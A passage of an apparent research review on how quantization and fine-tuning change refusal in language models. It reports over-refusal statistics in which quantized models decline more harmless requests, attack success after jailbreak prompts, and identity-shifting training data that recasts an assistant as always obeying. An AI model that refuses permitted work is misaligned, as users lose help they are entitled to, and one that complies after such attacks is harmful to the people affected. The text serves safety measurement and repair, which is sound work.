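| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | INT4 | Unsafe requests fulfilled | +4.3 | Complies more |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | AWQ | Unsafe requests fulfilled | −3.7 | Complies less |

### Helpfulness and over-refusal

Quantization can make a model less helpful by causing it to decline more harmless requests or answer them less well. Abbas and colleagues gave their eight small models the 250 safe prompts from XSTest. On average, the models declined 18.6% of them in 16 bits and 19.1% in NF4. These similar averages hide large changes in individual models. Over-refusal changed significantly in four of them, rising by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and falling by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

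These two models also show why a refusal test needs both harmful and harmless prompts. After quantization, the smaller model declined only one percentage point more of the AdvBench requests, but it became much more reluctant to answer harmless ones, which a test with only harmful requests would have missed. By these two measures, quantization improved the larger model, which still declined about 99% of the AdvBench requests and became more willing to answer harmless ones.

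Over-refusal has changed less in larger models. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested four ordinary models on 320 safe prompts that sound alarming, and NF4 changed none of their refusal rates by more than one point. In Kaya's tests, quantizing Llama 3.2 3B to 4 bits left its refusal rate about the same on plain safe requests but raised it by 5.7 points on safe requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

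How much quantization lowers answer quality depends on the task. Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on InFoBench, which contains explicit instructions, and on harmless requests from real users in the WildChat collection. INT4 lowered the success rate on WildChat from 66.0% to 57.7%, but lowered the InFoBench score by only one point. The researchers suggest that rounding harms answers to vague or subjective requests more than answers to precise instructions. The INT4 results fit that explanation, but AWQ lowered the InFoBench score more than the WildChat score, by 5.7 points compared with 3.7. INT8 lowered both scores by about three points, and since 8-bit rounding errors are small, changes of that size may be mostly noise.

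Kharinaev and colleagues tested whether Llama and Mistral could answer factual questions from supplied documents, two of which were distractions. AWQ lowered the share of replies containing the correct answer by about one point in both models. QUIK lowered it by almost 20 points in Mistral, where it also did the most damage to safety, so a quality check would have caught that failure. The safety loss from QuIP# in Llama would have been harder to catch, because accuracy fell by 1.8 points while the share of safe replies fell by 8.6.

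| Audit | Model | Format | Measure | Change, points | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | NF4 | Over-refusal | +22.4 | Less helpful |
| Abbas and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | NF4 | Over-refusal | +5.2 | Less helpful |
| Abbas and colleagues | SmolLM2 360M | NF4 | Over-refusal | −7.2 | More helpful |
| Abbas and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | NF4 | Over-refusal | −15.2 | More helpful |
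| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | NF4 | Over-refusal | +0.3 | About the same |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | INT4 | Success on everyday requests | −8.3 | Less helpful |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | AWQ | Instructions followed | −5.7 | Less helpful |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ | Correct answers from documents | −1.2 | Slightly less helpful |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral 7B | QUIK | Correct answers from documents | −19.9 | Less helpful |

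SmolLM2 360M answered more harmless requests, but its refusal rate on harmful ones also fell by 9.8 points. Its lower over-refusal is therefore part of a general shift towards answering, which a developer might not want.

### When the judge's errors change with precision

Abbas and colleagues give a formula for how a refusal detector's mistakes affect the result. If π is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the detector recognizes, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as refusals, then

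measured rate = sπ + f(1 − π).

If s and f are the same before and after quantization, a detector that does better than chance can understate a change in the refusal rate, but it can't show a change that didn't happen or reverse the direction of a real one. If s or f differs, the measured rate can change even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests both before and after quantization, and the detector never mistakes another reply for a refusal. If the detector recognizes 90% of the original model's refusals but only 70% of the quantized model's, the measured refusal rate falls from 72% to 56%.

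Real detectors make mistakes that could vary in this way. Abbas and colleagues first searched the opening 200 characters of each reply for any of 30 phrases. This missed refusals that spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe and refusals that came after a long introduction. The detector recognized only a third of the refusals in a hand-labelled sample, in which the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. After they fixed both problems, it recognized 80%.

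The corrected detector measured an average fall in refusal of 4.7 points under NF4. Using the human labels to adjust for its errors reduced the estimate to 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The remaining point of the fall consists of replies that neither refused nor gave harmful help. The adjustment assumes that the detector's errors are the same at both precisions within each group of similar replies. The team had only 51 relevant human labels, too few to settle whether that assumption holds.

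Disagreements between measures can be much larger. Banterhearts reports that phrase matching and the judge differed by more than 20 points in 23 of the 51 combinations. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the same research project, measures agreement between automated safety classifiers and judge models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.147 overall and 0.013 on AdvBench.

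A change in refusal style can also mislead both phrase matching and harm graders. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3 4B that its developers had trained to offer safe alternatives instead of plain refusals. It typically told the user that a request was illegal and then suggested something else. Phrase matching gave it a refusal rate of 0%, and the harm grader marked 34.5% of its replies to forbidden requests as harmful, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary model. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute the higher harm rate to the grader's bias toward short refusals.

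### Incoherent replies

A garbled reply neither helps nor refuses, and judges differ in how they count it. Agnihotri and colleagues found a clear example in Qwen3 1.7B, where INT4 quantization raised measured compliance on SORRY-Bench from 56.7% to 77.6% but also raised the share of incoherent replies from 3.1% to 42.0%. They counted a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats.

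Since 77.6% and 42.0% add up to more than 100%, at least 19.6% of all replies were both "compliant" and incoherent. That share is nearly as large as the 20.9-point rise in compliance. Some repetitive replies may still have contained harmful help, but much of the apparent loss of safety could be a loss of coherence.

A quality test that requires written output would have detected this damage. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. Multiple-choice scores showed little of it, and the TruthfulQA score rose by three points.

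Kharinaev and colleagues gave incoherent replies their own category in their human evaluation, which avoids this problem. For a 2-bit QuIP# version of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe replies fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and replies with gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. The rise in unsafe replies therefore accounts for only about half of the fall in safe ones. The judge model put the safe share at 84.3%, which suggests that it counted many of the incoherent replies as safe. Similar damage can therefore be scored as compliance in one audit and as safe behaviour in another.

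### Prompt sets, sampling and repeated runs

Some prompts leave little room for measurable change. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 99.8% of the AdvBench requests in 16 bits, so its refusal rate could hardly rise. Harder prompts can reveal larger changes. Kharinaev and colleagues found that safe replies from the AWQ version of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 0.6 points on the original prompt set and 3.6 points on their filtered one. When Qwen3 4B was quantized to INT4, its compliance rose more for deceptive requests than for the more severe violations in SORRY-Bench. Agnihotri and colleagues think subtle cases are more sensitive to rounding.

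Random sampling can add differences unrelated to quantization. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts produced a refusal under some combinations and compliance under others. Two runs would usually differ on fewer prompts than this, but one sampled reply per prompt is still a weak basis for comparing two models.

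Always choosing the most likely token removes this source of randomness, but Abbas and colleagues found another in LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method. It rounds the signals passing through the model as well as the weights, so small numerical differences between batches can change a reply. Reordering the prompts changed 35 of 520 refusal labels for SmolLM2 1.7B and 50 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 1 and 7 in 16 bits. NF4 rounds only the weights, and batching had almost no effect on it in their multiple-choice tests.

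In some models, churn under NF4 was still much larger than the net shift in refusal rate. For Gemma 3 1B, 17.7% of refusal labels changed, while the refusal rate fell by 6.2 points. About 12% of prompts therefore moved from refusal to compliance, and about 6% moved the other way.

Whether a model counts as a hidden-danger case can depend on the scoring method. Under NF4, SmolLM2 1.7B's refusal rate fell by 18.5 points. Abbas and colleagues also tested it on HaluEval, where a model has to choose a correct answer over a made-up one. Its accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they scored each answer separately, but fell by 13.6 points when they listed the answers as lettered options. The model is therefore a hidden-danger case only under the first method, which shows quality improving while refusal falls.

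The number of bits alone is a poor guide to how quantization changes behaviour, as two models that appear in more than one audit show. For Qwen3 1.7B, INT4 made 42% of replies incoherent in one audit, while in another NF4 raised refusal by two points and slightly lowered the share of harmful replies. For Llama 3.2 1B, refusal fell by 68 points with GPTQ and by 0.4 with NF4. The audits used different prompts, judges and software, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gap comes from the 4-bit build itself.

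## Why one 4-bit build changes refusal and another does not

Audits of finished models can't show why one 4-bit build loses refusals and another doesn't. One possible explanation is that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding weakens refusal, and audit results differ because some models are more fragile than others. The alternative is that the particular pattern of rounding errors matters, so two builds of the same model could shift in opposite directions.

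In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that generic disturbances, including random noise in the weights, can substantially weaken safety training, perhaps because the boundary between refusing and complying is too sharp.

The two explanations correspond to different terms in an approximation. Let C be the share of prompts a model complies with, and suppose the weights move by a times the rounding error E. For small changes,

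C(W + aE) ≈ C(W) + a·gᵀE + ½a²·EᵀHE,

where g describes how C responds to each weight and H describes its curvature. The middle term changes sign when E does and averages to zero over random errors. The last term stays the same when E is reversed. If any disturbance weakens refusal, the last term dominates and compliance rises either way. If the pattern matters, the middle term dominates, and reversing the error should reverse the shift.

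Kaya tested this by building models with artificial errors as large as the real ones. Earlier work, including *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024), had made similar comparisons for general performance. In that work, according to Kaya, artificial and real errors had similar effects in only some model families.

### Three models and an 8-bit comparison

Kaya used the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit build came from mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. By default, mlx-lm splits the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to the nearest 4-bit value.

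Each build received the same prompts as its 16-bit original, in two settings. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and continued a reply whose first eight tokens already complied. In the free start, it received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. A judge model classified each reply by whether it did what the prompt asked.

An 8-bit build of each model showed how much a nearly harmless change affects the labels. In the three models, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the forced-start replies matched the original's word for word, and 3% to 10% of the labels changed. But labels changed in both directions, and the net shifts of −1.2 to +0.7 points were too small to distinguish from zero. Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text, so the differences came from the weights.

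### Two shifts in opposite directions

At 4 bits, two of the models changed, each in a different setting. The table shows the shift in compliance, in percentage points.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of the changes, +6.2 and −10.3 points, are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With a forced start, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8% in the 4-bit build, which stopped complying on 54 prompts and started complying on 13. Compliance in its 8-bit build changed by only 1.3 points.

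The Llama build, which may look safer, is also the one that refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Of 210 such prompts, it newly refused 17 and stopped refusing 5, which is the 5.7-point rise mentioned earlier. It seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts in that style rather than better at recognizing harm, although Kaya did not plan this comparison in advance or correct it for multiple tests.

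Rounding mainly changed how Llama started its replies. When Kaya forced Llama to begin with "Sure, here is" on the same jailbreak prompts, the difference shrank to 1.3 points.

General damage doesn't explain these results. Kaya measured each build's perplexity on the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Perplexity rose by about 4% for Llama and about 15% for Qwen2.5-3B, yet Llama's compliance shifted more. MXFP4 raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30% but barely changed its forced-start behaviour.

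### Artificial errors of the same size

The controls change the arrangement, sign or size of E. Here they are for the earlier four-weight block, whose rounding errors were +0.0023, +0.0024, 0 and −0.0031.

| Version | First weight | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, W | 0.0120 | −0.0310 | 0.0500 | −0.0040 |
| Real error, W + E | 0.0143 | −0.0286 | 0.0500 | −0.0071 |
| Reversed, W − E | 0.0097 | −0.0334 | 0.0500 | −0.0009 |
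| One possible shuffle | 0.0089 | −0.0310 | 0.0523 | −0.0016 |
| Halved, W + ½E | 0.0131 | −0.0298 | 0.0500 | −0.0056 |
| Doubled, W + 2E | 0.0166 | −0.0261 | 0.0500 | −0.0103 |

Another control replaces the errors with random Gaussian noise, scaled so that each row of the matrix keeps the same total error. All these models are in 16-bit format, and only W + E contains the weights of a real 4-bit build.

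Kaya made three shuffled and three Gaussian versions for each of the two models that had shifted, and ran each model in the setting where its shift had appeared. The table again shows the change in compliance, in points.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E, stored in 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
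| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, neither clearly different from zero. Reversing E reversed both estimates. Neither reversed build differed significantly from the original, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit build.

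Comparing the real and reversed builds also roughly separates the two terms in the approximation. Half the difference between them gives the pattern-dependent part, which changes sign with E and is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama. Half their sum gives the part that doesn't change sign, which is +1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −3.3 for Llama. The pattern-dependent part is larger in magnitude in both models. In Llama, the other part suggests a shift towards less compliance, though one would expect more compliance if any disturbance weakened refusal.

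Compliance also changed almost in proportion to the size of the error. From the reversed error to the doubled error, the slope was +4.6 points per unit of E in Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 in Llama. Half the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but raised its perplexity by only about 0.5%, so a developer checking perplexity would probably miss the change in compliance.

Liu and colleagues define fragility as the average rise in a safety loss under random noise, and averaging removes the middle term of the approximation. Kaya's random controls estimate the same kind of average for compliance. With noise the size of 4-bit errors, the estimate was near zero in two models. Larger noise could still weaken refusal regardless of its pattern, because the last term grows with the square of the error.

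### How firm the attribution is

The controls are stronger evidence that the pattern of the error matters than that rounding errors differ from random ones. The six random Llama builds have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real shift is less than two standard deviations from their mean, so Llama's rounding error may come from the same distribution as the random errors and just have a larger effect than most. For Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation is about 2 points, roughly what sampling 562 prompts would produce on its own, and the real shift is nearly three standard deviations from the mean.

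Llama's shuffled builds also averaged −4.8 points, about half the real shift, while its Gaussian builds averaged +2.5. Shuffling preserves the average and total size of the errors in each group of 64, but Gaussian noise preserves neither. Some of Llama's shift may therefore come from the average and total size of the errors in each group rather than their exact arrangement, although three builds of each kind are too few to tell.

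Measurement is another weakness. Kaya was the only human annotator and saw the two replies to each request side by side, without knowing which build wrote which. Kaya's labels cover only the main forced-start comparison. By those labels, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was +19.4 points instead of +6.2, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33, so the direction is clearer than the size. Llama's free-start result depends entirely on judge models. Both the main judge and a second one, Llama Guard 3, showed a fall in compliance or unsafe output.

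Raising the reply limit from 128 to 384 tokens on 150 prompts left Llama's shift at −10.7 points and changed Qwen2.5-3B's from +4.0 to +6.0, so the shorter limit probably didn't cause either shift. But the models always chose the most likely token, while deployed chat models usually sample. All three models are small, and the third showed no significant shift, so the study can't establish how often 4-bit rounding changes refusal.

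### Same bit width, different shifts

Other 4-bit builds of the two models also gave different results.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Default, groups of 64 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | Build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama, while MXFP4 did the reverse. Q4_K_M shifted neither model. It uses 5.0 bits per weight, but the extra bits don't explain why Qwen2.5-3B didn't shift, because a default build with smaller groups and the same number of bits still shifted by +4.1 points.

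The overall similarity between two error patterns is also a poor guide to behaviour. For Llama, the errors in the MXFP4 and default builds had a median cosine similarity of only 0.07, yet both builds became less compliant. This is consistent with the approximation, because only the component of E along g contributes to the middle term. Two errors spread over billions of weights can be almost perpendicular and still have similar components along g.

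These results could help explain the conflicting audits, including Kadadekar's contrast between AWQ or GPTQ and GGUF. However, software differences remain a possible cause of that contrast, and Kaya's shifts are much smaller than the largest losses in Kadadekar's comparison.

### The shift survives in a 16-bit file

Adding the rounding error E to the original weights W gives the dequantized base, W4. In Kaya's test, W4 stored in 16 bits matched the 4-bit build's behaviour to within 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.5 points for Llama, and chose the same first token on at least 99.5% of test prompts. The shift therefore comes from the rounded weights, not from how the software performs 4-bit arithmetic.

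Kaya found a more visible fault that also persisted after conversion to 16 bits. On 200 harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to stop and invented the user's next message in 10.5% of replies. After conversion, the rate was 8.5%.

For QLoRA, this suggests that merging an adapter D into the dequantized base W4 could carry a refusal shift into an ordinary-looking 16-bit model, because the merged weights W4 + D still contain the quantization error E. Merging D into the original weights would remove E but keep any corrections for E that D had learned.

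That is an inference, because Kaya tested neither NF4 nor a QLoRA adapter, and D could cancel the shift, leave it alone or make it larger. Cancellation is most likely if the alignment data contain prompts like those that reveal the shift. An adapter trained only on plain harmful requests would be unlikely to correct Llama's new tendency to refuse prompts with jailbreak-style phrasing.

### The refusal direction survives compression

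Researchers have looked inside quantized models for a sign that refusal has changed. One candidate is the refusal direction, which is the model's average activations on harmful requests minus its average activations on harmless ones. Removing the component along this direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding the direction makes it refuse harmless ones.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compares the refusal direction before and after compression in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B chat models. The cosine similarity to the original direction was between 0.99 and 0.996 with LLM.int8() and AWQ, and between 0.34 and 0.90 with pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this difference explains why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones.

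Their own results show that the cosine predicts behaviour poorly. Two pruned versions of Llama 2 had almost the same similarity, 0.35 and 0.34, yet one complied with 17% of plain harmful requests, close to the original's 16%, and the other with 60%. They report compliance only for the original and pruned models, so they don't compare direction with behaviour in the quantized ones. Kadadekar made that comparison and couldn't tell from the direction which models had lost refusals.

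The model's activity can move along a direction even when the direction itself is stable. Kaya therefore measured the projection, which is how far the activity at the start of the generated text lies towards refusal. In Qwen2.5-3B, the real error lowered the projection by 0.80 with a forced start, as expected of a model that complies more. The projection fell by 0.36 when the error was halved and by 2.16 when it was doubled.

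But other builds did not fit the pattern. One Gaussian control lowered the projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither made the model significantly more compliant. Across 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, the link between projection and compliance was not statistically significant. It was slightly stronger across 14 builds of Llama, but doubling Llama's error moved the projection towards compliance while producing the largest fall in compliance of any build.

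The model's uncertainty about its first token also did not predict loss of refusal. *Technical Report 146*, which describes the internal tests behind the Kadadekar audit, found that AWQ raised this uncertainty and GPTQ lowered it, yet both methods produced builds that refused much less often.

In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou propose a different internal cause for losses of refusal when the KV cache is rounded. They studied channels, the individual positions in a model's internal activity, in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They attribute the losses to overlap between the channels that carry refusal and those with unusually large values. Large values make the rounding steps coarser, which damages refusal if it depends on the same channels. Weight rounding produces a different kind of error, and it isn't clear that the explanation applies there.

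### Margins explain churn better than direction

Another approach is to measure how close each decision was. Let the margin m be the model's score for refusing minus its score for complying, so the model refuses when m is positive. If rounding changes the margin to m′, the decision flips when m and m′ have opposite signs.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a proposal by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama that quantization shrinks margins roughly according to

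m′ ≈ cm + b,

with c usually below one. They report that the fit predicts flip rates in 16 language models. But shrinking alone can't flip a decision, because multiplying m by a positive number never changes its sign. Flips need the offset b or some noise around the line.

Suppose a 4-bit build multiplies each refusal margin by c = 0.9 and adds an offset b = −0.3. A margin of 0.2 becomes −0.12, so the model complies instead of refusing, while a margin of 1 becomes 0.6 and the model still refuses. Compliant replies have negative margins, which stay negative, so none of them flips to refusal. A negative offset therefore flips decisions only toward compliance, whereas noise flips them in both directions.

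*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the formula on a small classification model and found that rounding mostly lowered its margins instead of shrinking them. At 4 bits, c was 1.01 and b was −0.43, with more noise around the line than at 8 bits. At 3 bits, b fell to −1.23.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found no such one-sided effect on next-token choices in ordinary text. In 372 cases across several compression methods, a median of 50.4% of the changes at close decisions reduced the margin. Most methods also disturbed margins about as much as Gaussian noise that changed the model's predictions by the same amount. Similarly, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that, on test questions, quantization corrected about as many wrong answers as it introduced.

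Decisions with small margins are at risk of changing. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score replies during alignment training, under NF4 and other quantizers. In every setting, at least 88.9% of the preferences that changed had original margins within twice the typical noise. Different quantizers also tend to disturb the same text. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors on individual passages.

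How easily labels change can depend on the model and the prompt, while the direction of the shift depends on the build. Q4_K_M changed 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start labels and 11.5% of Llama's free-start labels, with no clear net direction. The default build changed 18.0% and about 17% of those labels, respectively, and shifted the overall rate in both cases.

Balanced noise can still produce a net shift when most of the close decisions lie on one side. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses this idea to explain why lower precision left refusals intact but made models endorse biased statements more often in open-ended replies. If a model refuses nearly every time, noise can turn some of its narrow refusals into compliance, but there are few compliant replies to turn into refusals. If this explained the shift in Kaya's experiment, the random controls should have shifted too, but their averages stayed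 near zero.

That leaves the offset b as a candidate for the missing predictor. A test using Kaya's set of real and artificial builds could measure the refusal margin on each prompt before the reply begins, fit c and b for each build, and check whether b tracks the change in compliance. If it does, developers could screen new builds without generating and judging full replies. Otherwise, the shift probably develops later in the reply, after the margin is measured.

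## Refusal in models that are both fine-tuned and quantized

Many deployed models are both fine-tuned and quantized, and either step can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. If the finished model complies with such requests, comparing it with the 16-bit original can't show which step was responsible. Separating the two effects requires two more models, one that is only fine-tuned and one that is only quantized.

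### Separating the two causes

The four models form a two-by-two table. These refusal rates on harmful requests are invented:

| | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 95% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned | 80% | 60% |

Fine-tuning alone costs 15 points and rounding alone costs 3. If the two effects simply added up, the model with both would refuse 77% of the requests. It refuses 60%, and the missing 17 points are the interaction:

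interaction = (60 − 80) − (92 − 95) = −17.

The first bracket is the effect of rounding on the fine-tuned model, and the second is its effect on the original. A negative interaction means the two steps together reduce refusal by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the fine-tuned and quantized model had refused 90% of the requests, the interaction would be +13, because rounding would have reversed much of what fine-tuning did.

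An interaction is harder to measure than a single rate because it combines the noise of four rates. If each rate has a standard error of two percentage points and the samples are independent, the interaction has a standard error of four percentage points.

The size of the interaction between fine-tuning and quantization depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose quantization raises the share of harmful replies from 1% to 2% in the original model and from 10% to 18% in the fine-tuned one. In percentage points, the interaction is +7 (8 minus 1). In odds (harmful replies divided by all others), quantization roughly doubles both, so there is almost no interaction. The choice of scale matters whenever a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

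When a developer fine-tunes in 16 bits and then rounds, the 16-bit and 4-bit models share the same update D. With QLoRA, the 4-bit model's adapter is trained on the rounded weights W4, while the adapter in the 16-bit comparison model is trained on the original weights W. The difference between the two models therefore includes the effect of training on a rounded base as well as the effect of rounding.

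### Extra safety training, then 4-bit weights

Liu and colleagues tested two chat models with and without extra safety training, each before and after rounding the weights to 4 bits. The extra training ran for 100 steps on 800 examples. Their description of the training set-up doesn't mention LoRA, so the update probably wasn't an adapter. The table gives attack success on HarmBench, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply, so lower is safer.

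| Model | Original, 16 bits | Original, 4 bits | Safety-trained, 16 bits | Safety-trained, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7% | 21.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 29.7% | 27.7% | 11.0% | 8.7% |

In Llama, rounding raised attack success by 10.3 points before the safety training and by 2.3 points after it, an interaction of −8.0 points. Rounding also multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by less after the training (1.4) than before it (2.2), so the choice of scale doesn't explain the interaction. The rates suggest about 300 prompts, which would put the interaction a little over two standard errors from zero. Two other ways of scoring the same replies gave interactions of −7.3 and −3.2 points. In Qwen2, the interaction was close to zero.

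So the added refusal training survived rounding in both models, and in Llama it seems to have protected the model against it.

Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well broke Qwen2, raising its perplexity from 7.6 to more than 3,200. The original model's attack success after this rounding was 0% according to the HarmBench classifier, 72% according to Llama Guard 3, and 100% according to a search for refusal phrases, so an interaction calculated from any of these figures would be meaningless.

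Liu and colleagues also tried to make the safety training more robust. They added ten steps that test how the loss changes when the weights move in random directions, and adjust the weights accordingly. The attack success rate on the 4-bit Llama model fell from 9.0% to 6.7%, the same rate as in 16 bits. But that drop is about seven prompts, and adjusting only the most sensitive layers left the rate at 9.0%.

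### Benign fine-tuning without any rounding

Fine-tuning can erode refusal even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) trained ordinary LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, medical questions or general instructions, then measured attack success on three sets of harmful requests. They also tested their own method, which trains edits to the model's activations and penalizes any part of an edit that falls along directions linked to refusal.

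| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

In a separate log of one training run, the same model started with an attack success rate of 7%. These results fill the two 16-bit cells and suggest that benign LoRA training alone can raise attack success by about 30 points. They need some caution because the LoRA model's exact-match score on GSM8K, 83.5%, is higher than its accuracy, even though exact match is meant to be the stricter measure.

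### Attack success in Q-resafe

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested refusal in QLoRA-trained models directly. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct, at 8 and 4 bits, with four methods:

- AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning
- AQLM, which replaces groups of weights with entries from a learned table and then fine-tunes
- LLM-QAT, which trains all the weights while simulating the rounding
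- QLoRA.

The last three methods need training data, and Chen and colleagues compared three kinds. The benign data consisted of ordinary conversations from UltraChat. The identity-shifting data contained no harmful content but recast the assistant as one that always obeys. The harmful data paired harmful requests with compliant replies. They call these quantization-assisting datasets, but training on them has the effect of fine-tuning, so most of the quantized models in the study are also fine-tuned.

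The table shows Llama's attack success on AdvBench. Before any fine-tuning or rounding, it was 0.3%.

| Training data | 16 bits | QLoRA, 8 bits | QLoRA, 4 bits | LLM-QAT, 4 bits | AQLM, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not reported | 41.7% | 42.3% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Identity-shifting | 68.2% | 76.7% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 75.5% |
| Harmful, smallest set | 50.0% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
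| Harmful, largest set | 80.3% | 92.1% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 81.9% |

Gemma started at 9.2%. With 4-bit QLoRA, it reached 39.4% after benign training, 68.6% after identity-shifting training (59.1% at 16-bit) and 61.3% after training on the smallest harmful set (42.3% at 16-bit).

Chen and colleagues conclude that QLoRA damages safety more than the other methods. The results support that for benign data, but they don't show that rounding is the reason. After training on the smallest harmful set, QLoRA's attack success in Llama exceeded the 16-bit figure by 35 points at 4 bits and 33 points at 8 bits. Rounding errors are about a sixteenth as large at 8 bits as at 4, so if rounding caused the gap, the 8-bit model should have been much closer to the 16-bit one. After benign training, QLoRA's attack success was also similar at 4 bits (42.3%) and 8 bits (41.7%), while LLM-QAT reached only 16.9% at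 4 bits. The training method seems to matter more than the number of bits, at least down to 4. Below that, QLoRA's attack success after benign training rose to 67.3% at 3 bits and 82.0% at 2.

The two-by-two comparison lacks a 16-bit figure for benign training, which an ordinary developer would need. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report figures of 33% to 40% for LoRA alone, so it could account for most of QLoRA's 42%, although their figures come from a newer model and different data.

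The only figure missing from the table for the harmful data is the attack success rate of the untuned 4-bit model. Chen and colleagues report 23.9% for plain NF4, apparently for the same Llama model without fine-tuning. With that figure, the interaction is +11.7 points for the smallest harmful set and −8.2 for the largest. The sign changes because the largest set had already raised attack success to 80%, so rounding could add little more.

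### Problems with the baseline

The 0.3% baseline may not be comparable with the other figures. According to Chen and colleagues, models without fine-tuning were tested with system prompts designed to produce safe replies. The fine-tuned models received a prompt telling them always to carry out the user's instructions, or a stronger version after identity-shifting training. If so, the prompt accounts for part of the rise from 0.3%, possibly a large part, given the XSTest results with and without a system prompt.

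It might also explain why 8-bit rounding looks so harmful in this study. Attacks succeeded 19.2% of the time under LLM.int8() without the safety patch, whereas audits of unmodified chat models have mostly found small changes at 8 bits.

The AWQ results are more clearly mismatched with the 0.3% baseline. Since AWQ needs no training data, the team tested it by varying sampling settings such as temperature, which weakens refusal even without quantization. In this test, attack success was 18% to 30% for the 16-bit Llama model and 30% to 42% for the 4-bit AWQ version. With the same settings for both, AWQ added 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points in Llama and 5.7 to 7.5 in Gemma. Comparing AWQ's highest figure, 42.4%, with the baseline would make the damage look more than twice as large as it was.

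The text and tables also disagree in places. For example, LLM-QAT's attack success rate in Llama after harmful training is 83.7% in the text but 71.2% in the table.

### How the Q-resafe patch works

Q-resafe is also the name of the team's repair method, which trains the quantized model to prefer the replies of the 16-bit original. For each prompt, both models write a reply. The original's reply, y⁺, counts as preferred and the quantized model's reply, y⁻, as rejected. The patch then uses the DPO loss:

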